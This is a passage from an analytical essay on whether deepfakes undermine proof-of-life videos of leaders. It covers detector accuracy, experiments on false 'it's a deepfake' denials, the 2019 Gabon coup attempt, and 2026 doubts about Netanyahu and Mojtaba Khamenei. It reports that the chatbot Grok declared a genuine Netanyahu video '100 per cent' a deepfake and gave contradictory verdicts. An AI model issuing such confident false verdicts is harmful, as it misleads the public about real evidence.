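|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% accurate detector | 16% | 0.2% |
| 31% | 90% accurate detector | 80% | 5% |
| 31% | Viewers like Xue and colleagues' | 43% | 21% |

Before forgery became easy, a convincing video reduced the officer's suspicion to 4%. Now that forgery is easy, a "real" verdict from the detector reduces it to 5%, nearly as low. If he instead watched the video carefully himself and thought it looked real, his suspicion would fall only to 21%.

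However, the detector helps only if its 90% accuracy holds for this particular fake. Palace staff could run their forgeries through the same software and broadcast one that passed. An officer who suspected this would learn very little from a "real" verdict.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with each clip tested. If a healthy president releases five genuine clips to answer his doubters, the detector has a 41% chance of flagging at least one as fake, assuming its errors are independent. Rivals need only one wrong result to circulate. In 2026, a chatbot labeled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as fake.

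### Does calling genuine evidence fake work?

Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with a total of 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. A control group saw no reply.

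Across the four experiments, both replies raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. The appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either reply. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

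The replies mostly failed with people who had watched video of the politician making the remark. In February 2021, neither reply had a significant effect. When Schiff and colleagues repeated the experiment in November 2022, the appeal to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, and the second experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high.

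The false claims did not lower general trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but an apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

Voters who become more supportive of a politician may still believe the evidence and forgive what happened. Schiff and colleagues found no significant change in belief until their last experiment, which used only written reports and asked more directly whether the politician had made the remark. In that experiment, 44% believed the politician had made it when they saw no reply, compared with about 35% when the politician falsely called the report fake. The results for belief are more relevant to coups than the larger and more consistent results for support, because an officer wondering whether the president is alive has to decide whether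 to believe the evidence.

All of these experiments took place before anyone could cheaply make realistic fake video. A short search turned up only one later experiment on video, and it was much smaller. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 people in Germany watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, alongside an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

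On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants who read the deepfake claim rated one politician 1.4 points higher and the other 1.1 points higher than those who read the apology did. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, though for one politician their average rating was close to "undecided". The claim again had no significant effect on trust in the media.

These effects look large partly because the deepfake claim was compared with an apology, which admits to being drunk at work. No group saw the video without a reply, so the experiment can't show whether the deepfake claim helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. Changes in whether people thought the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The participants were also mostly students judging foreign politicians they didn't know. The experiment gives good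 reason to doubt that video is still as resistant to false denials as it was in 2021, but it isn't conclusive.

Its subject is unusually close to leader incapacity, because slurred speech is also a symptom of a stroke. If someone leaked real footage of a president struggling to speak, his staff could call it a deepfake and might persuade some viewers.

### Do warnings make people doubt real footage?

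General warnings about deepfakes can make people suspicious of everything they watch. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Above some of the videos, the researchers placed a short warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

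The warning made participants more likely to call the video fake whether they saw the deepfake or the real recording, and did not help them tell the two apart. Among those who watched the deepfake, the share who thought it was a deepfake rose from 24% to 35%. Without the results for the real recording, that rise would have looked like better detection.

The second experiment used only a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for his party. The warning again made the 1,925 participants more likely to think the video was fake, and it also affected their beliefs about Romney's policies. This kind of doubt may be especially easy to raise about a real video that is surprising, such as a lively speech by a president everyone thinks is dying.

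Lewis and colleagues tested a more specific warning in a study of 1,093 British adults. Two groups received no warning. One watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and the other watched four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34% of the first group and 33% of the second said yes, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion.

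The researchers told a third group that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 22% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random. The rest labelled at least one genuine clip as fake. The warning gave participants a reason to find a fake, but officers may feel the same pressure if they hear a rumour that the palace is faking the president's appearances.

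Some viewers doubt real footage even without such a warning. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) asked people whether a video had been digitally altered, and some who had watched the unaltered version said yes. The question itself may have prompted their doubt.

Labelling a video as fake doesn't fully remove its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes experiments in which deepfakes kept some of their influence on viewers who had been explicitly warned. A fake video of a ruler's death could therefore do some damage even after his staff had exposed it.

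### From voters to officers

Evidence from Sudan's civil war is closer to the problem of a ruler's proof of life. Early in the war, army supporters claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who led the enemy paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed recordings of him as AI-made, although an article in the AI Incident Database reports that independent analysis had found them genuine with high confidence. According to the Sudan Tribune (2026), one pro-army commentator analysed Hemedti's voice and movements on air and concluded that he was watching an AI-generated robot or a body double.

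*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports. Of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, 53% believed it was real. The other 47% distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed argues that many people rejected the videos because they wanted him dead. In the same survey, 33% said the news of his death had made them happy.

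Denial doesn't always work in Sudan. In 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic but embarrassing leaked recording as AI-made. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91% distrusted it and only 2% accepted it. Many commenters knew Ardol's reputation and thought the recorded remarks sounded like him. People who comment online are not a random sample, but the contrast with Hemedti fits Mohamed's view that audiences judge a recording largely by what they already think of the people involved.

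Officers may be better judges of a ruler's video than these audiences. Some have met him and know how he talks, and the review of 40 studies lists familiarity with the person among the factors that affect detection. A survey participant also loses nothing by being wrong, but an officer could be shot for a mistake, so he has good reason to telephone someone at the palace before he decides. Strong motives can also bias an officer, since a colonel who expects to lose his command may want to believe the president is dead as much as Hemedti's enemies wanted to believe Hemedti was.

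In the experiments by Schiff and by Grohmann, the politician in the recording denied it, and people who liked that politician had a reason to accept the denial. Neither team tested an accusation from a rival, such as a general who calls the president's video fake. The effect of that accusation depends on how much other officers trust the general.

The detection studies also test a narrower judgment than officers have to make, because a participant who correctly identifies a clip as real gets full credit even if the clip is three years old.

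An officer who can recognise genuine footage still has to consider colleagues who can't. If ten colonels watch a genuine video and are as prone to false alarms as Xue and colleagues' participants, three or four of them will think it is fake, and the others can't easily tell which ones. They could do much better by pooling their judgements. In the 2023 speech study, averaging many listeners' answers raised their AUROC from about 74% to about 95%. But a colonel who tells his colleagues that the president's broadcast looks fake is suggesting that they may no longer have to obey the president, and one of them may report him.

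## Did a suspected deepfake cause the 2019 coup attempt in Gabon?

A suspected deepfake probably did not cause the coup attempt in Gabon on 7 January 2019. The soldiers behind it complained that a video of President Ali Bongo showed a very sick man, not that it was forged. Other people in Gabon suspected a forgery, and later writers confused the two complaints.

### From the stroke to the address

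Bongo's family had ruled Gabon, an oil producer in central Africa, since 1967. On 24 October 2018 he had a stroke in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. MIT describes the government's statements over the next few weeks as vague and at times conflicting. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video*, the vice president announced the stroke only on 9 December and said Bongo remained in good shape. Africanews' *I am now fine, Ali Bongo tells Gabonese in New Year message* (2019) reports that the public saw one photograph and two silent videos of him in the two months after he fell ill. Many people guessed that he was incapacitated or dead.

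Officials had good reason not to call President Ali Bongo unfit. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate would then have taken over and held an election within 60 days, and the ruling family had no agreed candidate. On 14 November 2018, the Constitutional Court let them avoid this by adding a paragraph to the constitution that allowed others to perform some of the president's functions while he was "temporarily unavailable" for any reason. The Coalition pour la Nouvelle République (2018), an opposition alliance, protested that the court had taken powers that belonged to the legislature.

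Bongo recorded his traditional New Year's address in Rabat, Morocco, where he was convalescing, and the government released it on 31 December. He admitted he had been through "a difficult period" and, according to Japan's embassy in Gabon, promised to return very soon. He looked healthy at first glance, but his right arm was strangely immobile and he mumbled parts of the speech, according to a Politico article excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019). Critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual number.

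Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo in the previous two elections, told Mother Jones that the video was a deepfake. He said that Bongo's face and eyes hardly moved, that his eyes moved out of sync with his jaw, and that someone had fused pieces of several faces into one.

### The morning of 7 January

A week after the address, before dawn, about ten soldiers forced their way into the state radio station in the capital, Libreville. Their leader, 26-year-old Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, introduced himself on air as deputy commander of the Republican Guard, which protects the president. Ujamaa Live's *Who was the soldier who led Gabon’s failed coup?* describes him as deputy commander of the guard of honour, a lower post. Ondo Obiang announced a "national restoration council" and told soldiers to find weapons and seize armouries, barracks and airports.

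Almost nobody joined Ondo Obiang. According to the Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon*, the group had no support in the military hierarchy and did not control the Republican Guard's weapons. Police dispersed about 300 people who had gathered outside the station. Gendarmes stormed the building, killed two of the plotters and freed five employees the soldiers had taken hostage. According to the timeline in Financial Afrik's *Gabon coup d'Etat en cours minute après minute* (2019), the government confirmed four arrests just after 10 a.m. local time. Early that afternoon, security forces found Ondo Obiang under a bed in a house near the station.

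### What the forensic examiners found

The first experts to examine the address could not say for certain whether it was a deepfake. For Mother Jones, the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid compared it with several other videos of Bongo and found that neither the speech patterns nor the face matched. "Something doesn't look right," he said, but he would not give a definite verdict. Deeptrace, a company that sells deepfake detection, told the magazine that it did not think the video was a deepfake but was also unsure.

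Farid's comparison had a weakness. The footage released between the stroke and the address was silent, so any recordings he used to compare speech were probably from before the stroke. If the stroke had affected the president's speech, a genuine video would also fail to match them.

By September 2019 Deeptrace's staff were more confident. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation, although its account of the case does not describe the tests. According to MIT, Bongo's odd appearance probably resulted from makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

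Finding no traces of forgery does not prove that a video is real, because heavy compression can hide them, as Internet Without Borders, a digital rights group that looked into the address, notes in *Gabon*. The medical evidence is more persuasive. Strokes commonly weaken one arm and slur speech, and viewers noticed both. A forger trying to show a healthy president would probably not have added them. Marc Ona Essangui, a prominent activist, accused the government of hiding Bongo's unfitness for office, and proof of a forgery would have supported his accusation. Yet he believed that the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could explain how he looked and spoke.

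Bongo flew home on 15 January to attend the inauguration of a new government, but officials kept out the press and the public, and he was back in Morocco that evening. When he appeared at a parade in August, the authorities withdrew the accreditation of a Radio France Internationale correspondent who had reported on his physical condition. They also threatened the news agency Bloomberg with legal action for revealing that he was in hospital in Britain. Unsurprisingly, doubts persisted. In December 2019 Julie Owono, who ran Internet Without Borders, told Politico that people were still wondering whether an impersonator was serving as president.

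### What the soldiers said about the video

Financial Afrik published the full French text of Ondo Obiang's statement. He began with the New Year's address. He said it was meant to end the debate about the president's health but had instead "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry the burdens of office. He accused hardliners in the regime of using Bongo as an object and of "staging a sick man" who lacked several of his physical and mental faculties. He called the speech a sorry spectacle that shamed Gabon before the world.

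He also spoke of "manipulation" and "theatricality". In context, he was accusing people of presenting a real patient on camera as fit to govern, though someone who already believed the video was a deepfake could take those words as a reference to forgery. His argument depended on the footage being genuine, since a forged video would have been no evidence of Bongo's condition.

The address helped show that the president was alive but made him look less able to govern. Ondo Obiang accepted it as proof that the president was alive and used it against the people who had released it.

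### Forgery, illness or older grievances?

The main evidence that the suspected deepfake caused the coup attempt is timing. People doubted the video, and soldiers acted a week after its release. But it is unclear how widely the deepfake theory had spread by 7 January. Internet Without Borders notes that the news site Gabon Review raised the possibility of a deepfake that month, while Mother Jones published Moubamba's argument in March.

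The suspicion might still have had an indirect effect. If the plotters thought most citizens disbelieved the palace's video, they might have expected more people to answer their call. But Ondo Obiang did not mention a forgery in his statement, and he is not known to have done so at his trial.

Bongo's visible illness is a much better supported cause than the suspected deepfake, because it was Ondo Obiang's first complaint. It is less clear whether seeing the illness changed his mind. The country had known about the stroke for a month, and he may have chosen the address as the easiest public justification for a coup he already wanted to attempt.

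His testimony in June 2021 suggests as much. L'Union (2021), a Gabonese daily, reported it second-hand from a prisoners' organisation. In that version, he noticed weapons being moved and mercenaries present soon after the stroke, suspected that members of the president's circle were preparing to take power, and decided on a counter-attack. His lawyer told the paper that the soldiers had complete confidence in Bongo and were there to protect him.

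This account was convenient for Ondo Obiang, who had faced a possible life sentence, and it is hard to reconcile with a broadcast that announced a transition to a new government. But both the account and the broadcast blamed the people around Bongo more than Bongo himself. If the testimony is even partly true, the struggle for power during the president's absence mattered to Ondo Obiang before the New Year's video existed. The court sentenced him and two others to 15 years in prison and acquitted six co-defendants, according to Daily Monitor's *Three soldiers behind Gabon's failed 2019 coup jailed for 15 years*.

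Older grievances also feature heavily in the statement. Ondo Obiang accused those in power of having young Gabonese murdered on the night of 31 August 2016, after Bongo's disputed re-election, and called the country's institutions illegitimate. Global Voices' *Military officers seize power in Gabon following disputed elections* (2023) cites the government's count of three dead and 105 injured in the violence. Ondo Obiang seems to have been sincere, since on the tenth anniversary, by then out of prison, he paid tribute to the victims and announced a memoir (Bekwen, *Violences postélectorales de 2016*, 2026).

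Bongo's absence helps explain why the soldiers waited until 2019, which anger about 2016 can't explain. The Egmont Institute's analysis describes growing uncertainty after the Constitutional Court's decision about who was running the country, and reports of rivalry between the president's half-brother, who was in charge of intelligence, and his chief of staff. The address could then explain why the soldiers acted that week. Another possible reason is that they wanted to act before a new government took office, which Financial Afrik noted was expected on 11 January.

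The evidence best fits the explanation that soldiers with an existing political grievance saw an opportunity in the president's absence and used his address as the occasion to act. His visible illness probably affected the timing and certainly the justification. Ondo Obiang could have read out the same statement even if nobody in Gabon had heard of deepfakes. He would have had to open it differently, though, if Bongo had moved and spoken normally.

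### How the deepfake story hardened

On the day of the attempt, DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) quoted the soldiers' "reinforced doubts" line and did not mention deepfakes. Mother Jones brought the theory to an international audience in March. Its article was careful about the evidence but reported that the military had cited "the video's oddness" as proof that something was wrong with the president. Readers could take "oddness" to mean that Bongo looked ill or that the video looked fake.

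In May 2019, Al Bawaba published an article headlined *A Military Coup in Gabon Inspired by a Potential Deepfake Video*. The article still described the soldiers as treating the video as evidence that Bongo was unfit.

Ajder and colleagues then brought the story to its widest audience. They presented Gabon as a leading example of "the destabilizing political impact of deepfakes", although in the same passage they reported no signs of manipulation. They argued that awareness of deepfakes was already undermining trust in real video. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns what the soldiers or the public believed, and Ajder and colleagues offered little evidence that this belief had motivated the soldiers.

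News reports soon dropped the explanation. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) said the technology was creating real political crises. Inquirer's *Porn, politics are key targets in 'deepfakes'* listed Gabon among cases "targeting political leaders", which reverses Moubamba's original accusation that the government had made the fake to protect its leader.

More careful writers accepted that the video was probably real and treated the case as a lesson in false suspicion. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) concluded that the "mere idea of deepfakes" had been enough to speed up the unravelling. Gizmodo's *‘Deepfake’ Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon* went further, saying frustrated opponents had used the deepfake argument "as a justification to take action". The soldiers' own text contains no such argument. Gabon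 is therefore good evidence that people will call a real video of a sick leader fake, but not that doing so leads to coups.

### Bongo's fall in 2023

Bongo remained president for more than four and a half years after the attempt. He ran for a third term in August 2023 and, according to Fact-Check Ghana's *The Gabon coup*, campaigned widely to dispel claims that the stroke had left him unfit. On 30 August, hours after election officials declared him the winner, officers announced on state television that they had taken over. Their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, commanded the Republican Guard, which gave them the weapons that Ondo Obiang's group had lacked.

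The officers said they wanted to prevent another crisis like the one in 2016, according to Global Voices. A text published by Direct Infos Gabon (2023) justified the coup as the end of a corrupt regime that had crushed liberty. Bongo then appeared in a video from what he said was his residence, asking friends around the world to "make noise". A communications company that had worked for the presidency confirmed to the BBC that the footage was authentic, according to MyJoyOnline's *Gabon President Bongo calls on friends to make noise over coup*. His captors had never claimed that he was dead, and the video did not restore him to power.

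In August 2025 Oligui Nguema's government granted amnesty to participants in both coups, and Ondo Obiang left prison on 30 August, according to International IDEA's *Gabon* (2025).

Bongo's health may have contributed indirectly to his fall. In November 2025 a court sentenced his wife, Sylvia, and his son Noureddin to 20 years in prison for corruption. International IDEA reported that prosecutors accused the two of exploiting Bongo's poor health to run Gabon for their own profit. If the prosecutors were right, the soldiers who attempted the 2019 coup were partly right about who was governing, and resentment of the family may have made officers readier to act in 2023. But both defendants denied the charges, and the court tried them in their absence over two days, in a country led by the general who had overthrown Bongo.

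## What happened in 2026 when Israel's and Iran's leaders were asked to prove they were alive?

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed in March 2026 that he was alive, but many people online refused to believe it. Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, took office that same month and by early December had released no new picture or recording of himself that outsiders could verify. Neither man was overthrown in a coup. Israel's government carried on as before, while in Iran much of the supreme leader's authority seems to have passed to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force that also has great political and economic power. AI fakes and false claims that real footage was AI-generated did much to sustain doubts about Netanyahu, whereas Khamenei's absence would have caused doubt without them.

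On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Mojtaba's father, who had been supreme leader since 1989. Iran answered with missiles and drones. By the second week of the war, rumours were spreading that the leaders of Israel and Iran were dead or badly hurt.

### How the rumour about Netanyahu grew

The earliest stories relied on mislabelled videos rather than AI. On 9 March people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed Netanyahu's brother and hit the prime minister's house. EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires* traced one supposed video of a burning family home to New Jersey and another to the 2001 World Trade Center attack.

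Tuquero (2026) traced the rumour for the American fact-checker PolitiFact in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*. Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Guards, helped start it by repeating remarks that a former weapons inspector made on a Russian-backed channel. People then treated ordinary events as clues, including two American envoys' cancelled visit to Israel and Netanyahu's absence from a military cabinet meeting on 11 March. On 12 March someone interrupted a television interview with the US Treasury secretary because the president wanted to see him. A post that took this as a sign of Netanyahu's death drew 8.3 million views.

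AI fakes appeared to support the rumour that Netanyahu was dead. A video posted on 11 March showed a man who looked like him lying on rubble, although two of the workers around him seemed to merge and a third vanished. Someone also forged a screenshot in which the prime minister's office appeared to admit that it was trying to contact him. Between 9 and 17 March, the words "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms. That figure measures attention better than belief, because people who mocked or denied the rumour could use the same words.

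Iranian state media broadcast some of the conspiracy theories to Iranians who had no other source of news because of an internet blackout, according to Mediaweek, which drew on BBC reporting. On 15 March the state news agency reported that the Guards had vowed to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive, a condition that helped keep the rumour going whether or not the Guards believed it.

### Five appearances in about a week

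| Date | What Netanyahu did | What doubters pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Gave a press briefing, with reporters on a video link | A sixth finger |
| 15 March | Ordered coffee in a Jerusalem café | A cup still full after a sip, a screen showing 2024 |
| 16 March | Chatted with people outdoors | A ring that seemed to vanish |
| 17 March | Met the American ambassador | The shape of his ears |
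| About 19 March | Held another press conference | A sleeve that seemed to change |

The sixth finger that viewers thought they saw on Netanyahu's hand was part of his palm. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, blamed a trick of the light and found normal hands in the full recording. Netanyahu had also talked with reporters during the briefing, which would have been much harder to fake than a hand. But a blurry still of the hand was easier to share than the whole briefing. Viewers were also relying on an outdated test. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, a report for the news agency AFP, pointed out that the best AI generators now rarely add fingers.

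Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, added to the confusion. On 13 March it told users that the extra finger was a classic sign of AI. Two days later Netanyahu posted the café video, in which he joked about his death and held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Grok told a user it was "100 per cent sure" the video was a deepfake, according to NDTV (2026). Its stated reasons were that a prime minister would not chat about secret operations in a café and that nobody had reported such a visit. The café posted its own photographs of the visit. Grok called another Netanyahu video both "satirical AI-generated content" and "authentic, real-world footage", The Logical Indian reported.

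Other supposedly neutral checks failed. One detection tool rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, while others rated it genuine. X users can write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, but one such note called the genuine outdoor video fake. The OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded the real videos as suspected deepfakes.

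Specialists who examined the café video mostly reached the right answer. The Indian fact-checker BOOM sent it to WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, which passed it to three independent teams. The teams examined lip movements, facial muscles, gaze and sound, and looked for inconsistent pixels. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that none of the teams found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some tools had flagged the area around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. GetReal Security, Hany Farid's company, also found no sign of AI. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, who had studied how people and software can detect deepfakes together, got mixed results from their own analysis but found that the screen in the café showed 2026, not 2024.

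Simpler checks, which did not depend on whether Netanyahu's skin or sleeve looked natural, were at least as convincing. PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves behind him to a 2025 video of the same café. Reuters verified where and when he had filmed the clip, according to the AI Incident Database.

The US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, told Netanyahu on camera that the president had asked him to make sure the prime minister was all right. Huckabee was a real witness, but he represented Israel's ally in the war, so anyone who thought Israel was faking its prime minister could easily think the United States was helping.

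Chowdhury argues that people believed Netanyahu less as he produced more evidence. That may be true of the people posting about it, but nobody quoted in the article had measured belief before and after each video. Doubters kept posting, while viewers satisfied by the café clip had little reason to say so.

### Why Israel's government carried on

There is no sign that any Israeli minister, commander or allied government behaved as if Israel had lost its prime minister. His office dismissed the rumours and said he was fine, and major news organisations covered his 12 March briefing as ordinary news. The ministers and generals whose meeting he had missed could phone or visit him.

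So verification did not fail in Israel in the sense used so far, because the evidence was good enough to settle whether Netanyahu was alive, even though part of the public rejected it. The episode is strong evidence that people will dismiss genuine proof of life. It provides little evidence about whether such doubts can cause a coup, because the people who doubted he was alive did not command troops, and Israel's commanders had no reason to share their doubts.

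### Iran's unseen leader

After Ali Khamenei's death, an interim council ran Iran until 8 March, when the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's 56-year-old son, Mojtaba. He had worked behind the scenes in his father's office for decades but had never held a government post, and the public had rarely seen or heard him.

A news anchor read out Mojtaba Khamenei's first message on 12 March. In it, he promised to avenge Iran's dead and keep the Strait of Hormuz closed, according to NDTV's *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence*. AFP counted a dozen written messages from him by early June, in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. Officials released some later statements in what they said was his handwriting. A message that mentions last week's events must be recent, but an aide could have written it.

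While Iran's new supreme leader stayed out of public view, state-backed media showed invented footage of him. *Iran's new supreme leader has yet to appear*, a March analysis by Gharagozlou for CNN, describes AI videos of him addressing large crowds and standing beside his father at important moments, none of which had happened. In April, Salem reported in *Iran's new supreme leader is nowhere to be seen*, also for CNN, that the regime had used AI videos to show him delivering messages. A man in Tehran told CNN that people were calling him "the AI supreme leader".

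Mojtaba Khamenei's opponents also had a fake. In March a video seemed to show supporters cheering a cardboard cutout of him. The Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Displays Taped-Together Cardboard Cutout of Mojtaba Khamenei* reported the cutout as real, citing an Israeli journalist. NDTV described the video as AI-generated, and Ynet's *'The AI leader'* reported that supporters in the actual footage were holding only his photograph.

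The short, undated clip that Mehr released in August revealed little about Mojtaba Khamenei's condition. His most telling absence was in July, when Iran held a week of funeral ceremonies for his father. The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) gives the official reason as "severe security risks and intelligence threats". A Reuters report, carried by Aaj TV as *How the absence of Mojtaba Khamenei is becoming a liability for Iran* (2026), noted that he did not send even a written message to the main ceremonies. His three brothers led prayers over the coffin, and a grandson of the republic's founder agreed to speak for him at a ceremony the next day.

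More than 20 Iranians whom Reuters contacted in the weeks around the funeral were worried about Khamenei's absence, though they were not a representative sample. A shop owner in Isfahan accepted that Khamenei should stay out of public for his safety, but said that people needed to see a leader running the country, even an injured one. He wanted evidence that Khamenei was governing as well as alive.

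### Who has met him?

In March one of President Masoud Pezeshkian's sons, a government adviser, wrote that the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was injured but safe, relying on what better-informed people had told him. In May the president said that he had met Khamenei and that Khamenei's condition was improving. Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reports that Pezeshkian has met him several times since March, including once in early August.

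But Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in July that he had never met the supreme leader and suggested that only a "very small number" of people in the regime had, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *‘I’ve never met supreme leader,’ says Iranian foreign minister* (2026). Araghchi was then helping to negotiate an end to the war.

Araghchi's and Pezeshkian's statements can both be true if Khamenei sees the president and very few others. But Araghchi's is more believable because it embarrassed his own government. Pezeshkian's helped reassure the public, and he gave outsiders no way to check it.

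Reports of Khamenei's injuries disagree, and most rest on people who would not give their names.

- A CNN source said in March that he had a fractured foot, a bruised left eye and minor cuts to his face.
- The US defence secretary said in March that he was "likely disfigured", but offered no evidence.
- Senior sources told Reuters in July that he had facial disfigurement and other injuries, was making decisions, and was not yet well enough to appear.
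- Israeli officials told Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, that he was alive but badly wounded.
- President Donald Trump said in August that the whole left side of his body had been very seriously wounded, but that he was probably not dead.

In July, an Israeli defence source told the Saudi broadcaster Al Hadath that Khamenei had left Iran and that Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of the Guards, was writing Khamenei's statements with other officers. This claim deserves little weight because it came from an anonymous official of a country at war with Iran, through a broadcaster from a rival state. The American and Israeli statements that Khamenei is alive deserve more weight, because both governments could have used a credible report of his death to unsettle Iran.

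### From September to early December

Nothing since September has settled the matter. On 24 September an Iranian ayatollah, Mohsen Heidari Alekasir, told the Qatari-owned outlet Al Araby that people had pulled Khamenei from the rubble of a Tehran hospital early in the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Heidari* reports that, in his account, Khamenei had been hurt before the war began. The usual account is that the strikes of 28 February injured him, so even Iranian officials disagree about when he was hurt. The ayatollah also said that Khamenei had not met the full Assembly of Experts because a large gathering would endanger everyone, and that he could hold individual meetings in secret.

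In late October the judiciary announced that its chief, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, had met Khamenei to discuss domestic and international issues. It gave no date or place and released no footage. Ejei is a second senior official named as having seen him, but the announcement has the same weakness as the president's accounts.

On 2 December the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential clerical body, declared Khamenei a *marja*, a religious authority whose rulings Shia Muslims may choose to follow. The same society had given his father this rank in 1994, five years after he took power. Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Unseen for nine months* that the endorsement is not evidence of Khamenei's personal circumstances. The clerics cited his studies, teaching and selection as leader, none of which shows his current condition. They were building up his authority, though, which they would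 be less likely to do if they expected an announcement of his death soon.

Three days later, at the Doha Forum, someone asked Araghchi whether he had still not met the supreme leader. He said that this was "still the case" but did not matter, because Khamenei was fully in control and officials had ways to communicate with him. Araghchi had not spoken to Khamenei by telephone either, according to the Israeli site NEWSru (2026). ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026) reports that a deal in June had stopped the fighting only briefly, and that Iran and the United States were still exchanging strikes, though less often.

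### Authority moves to the Guards

The Guards answer directly to the supreme leader, so they have unusual freedom when he cannot supervise them. People close to the leadership told Reuters, in a report carried by L'Orient Today, that the Guards began taking a larger part in strategy within days of Ali Khamenei's death. By May, Reuters was describing the new leader's role as "largely to legitimize decisions made by his generals", according to CBS News' *Trump says Iran's government is in a "state of collapse"* (2026). In August, The National (2026) quoted a think tank that called the Guards "the centre of power in Iran".

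A dispute in April shows a problem the leader's absence caused. Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz open to commercial shipping, and supporters of the regime attacked him for giving Trump a victory. Fars News, a state-linked outlet, complained that Iranian society was in "a state of confusion". Another said the move needed the leadership's approval. Ali Khamenei used to settle arguments like this by commenting in public. This time the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, a former Guards commander, gave a national address to assure people that the leadership was united.

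The best evidence about who was making decisions comes from Araghchi, because he spoke on the record and belonged to the group he described. He said in July that a committee of six, rather than the full Supreme National Security Council, had made the urgent decisions in the talks with the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks* reported the admission, and the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) gave more detail. The members included Pezeshkian, Ghalibaf, Araghchi and the council's secretary, Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, but Araghchi did not name the other two. The committee acted on its own because the top leadership was sometimes hard to reach.

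The committee includes the president and the foreign minister, so it is not simply a Guards body. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) likewise describes decisions made by a mixed group of soldiers, clerics and civilians. But the Guards may have gained more influence since then. By December Mohsen Rezaei, another former Guards commander, was secretary of the security council and had appointed conservatives to oversee energy, infrastructure, food security and economic resilience, which a civilian president would normally expect to control.

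Most analysts who describe this shift are outside Iran, and several work for organisations hostile to its government. They also rely on the same few anonymous reports from Reuters and CNN, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of the shift would have happened anyway. Sanam Vakil of the London think tank Chatham House told CBS News that the Guards had been gaining power for decades, through business and through former members who went into politics. Wars also usually strengthen generals. Any new leader would have started out weaker than Ali Khamenei, who needed years to establish his authority after 1989.

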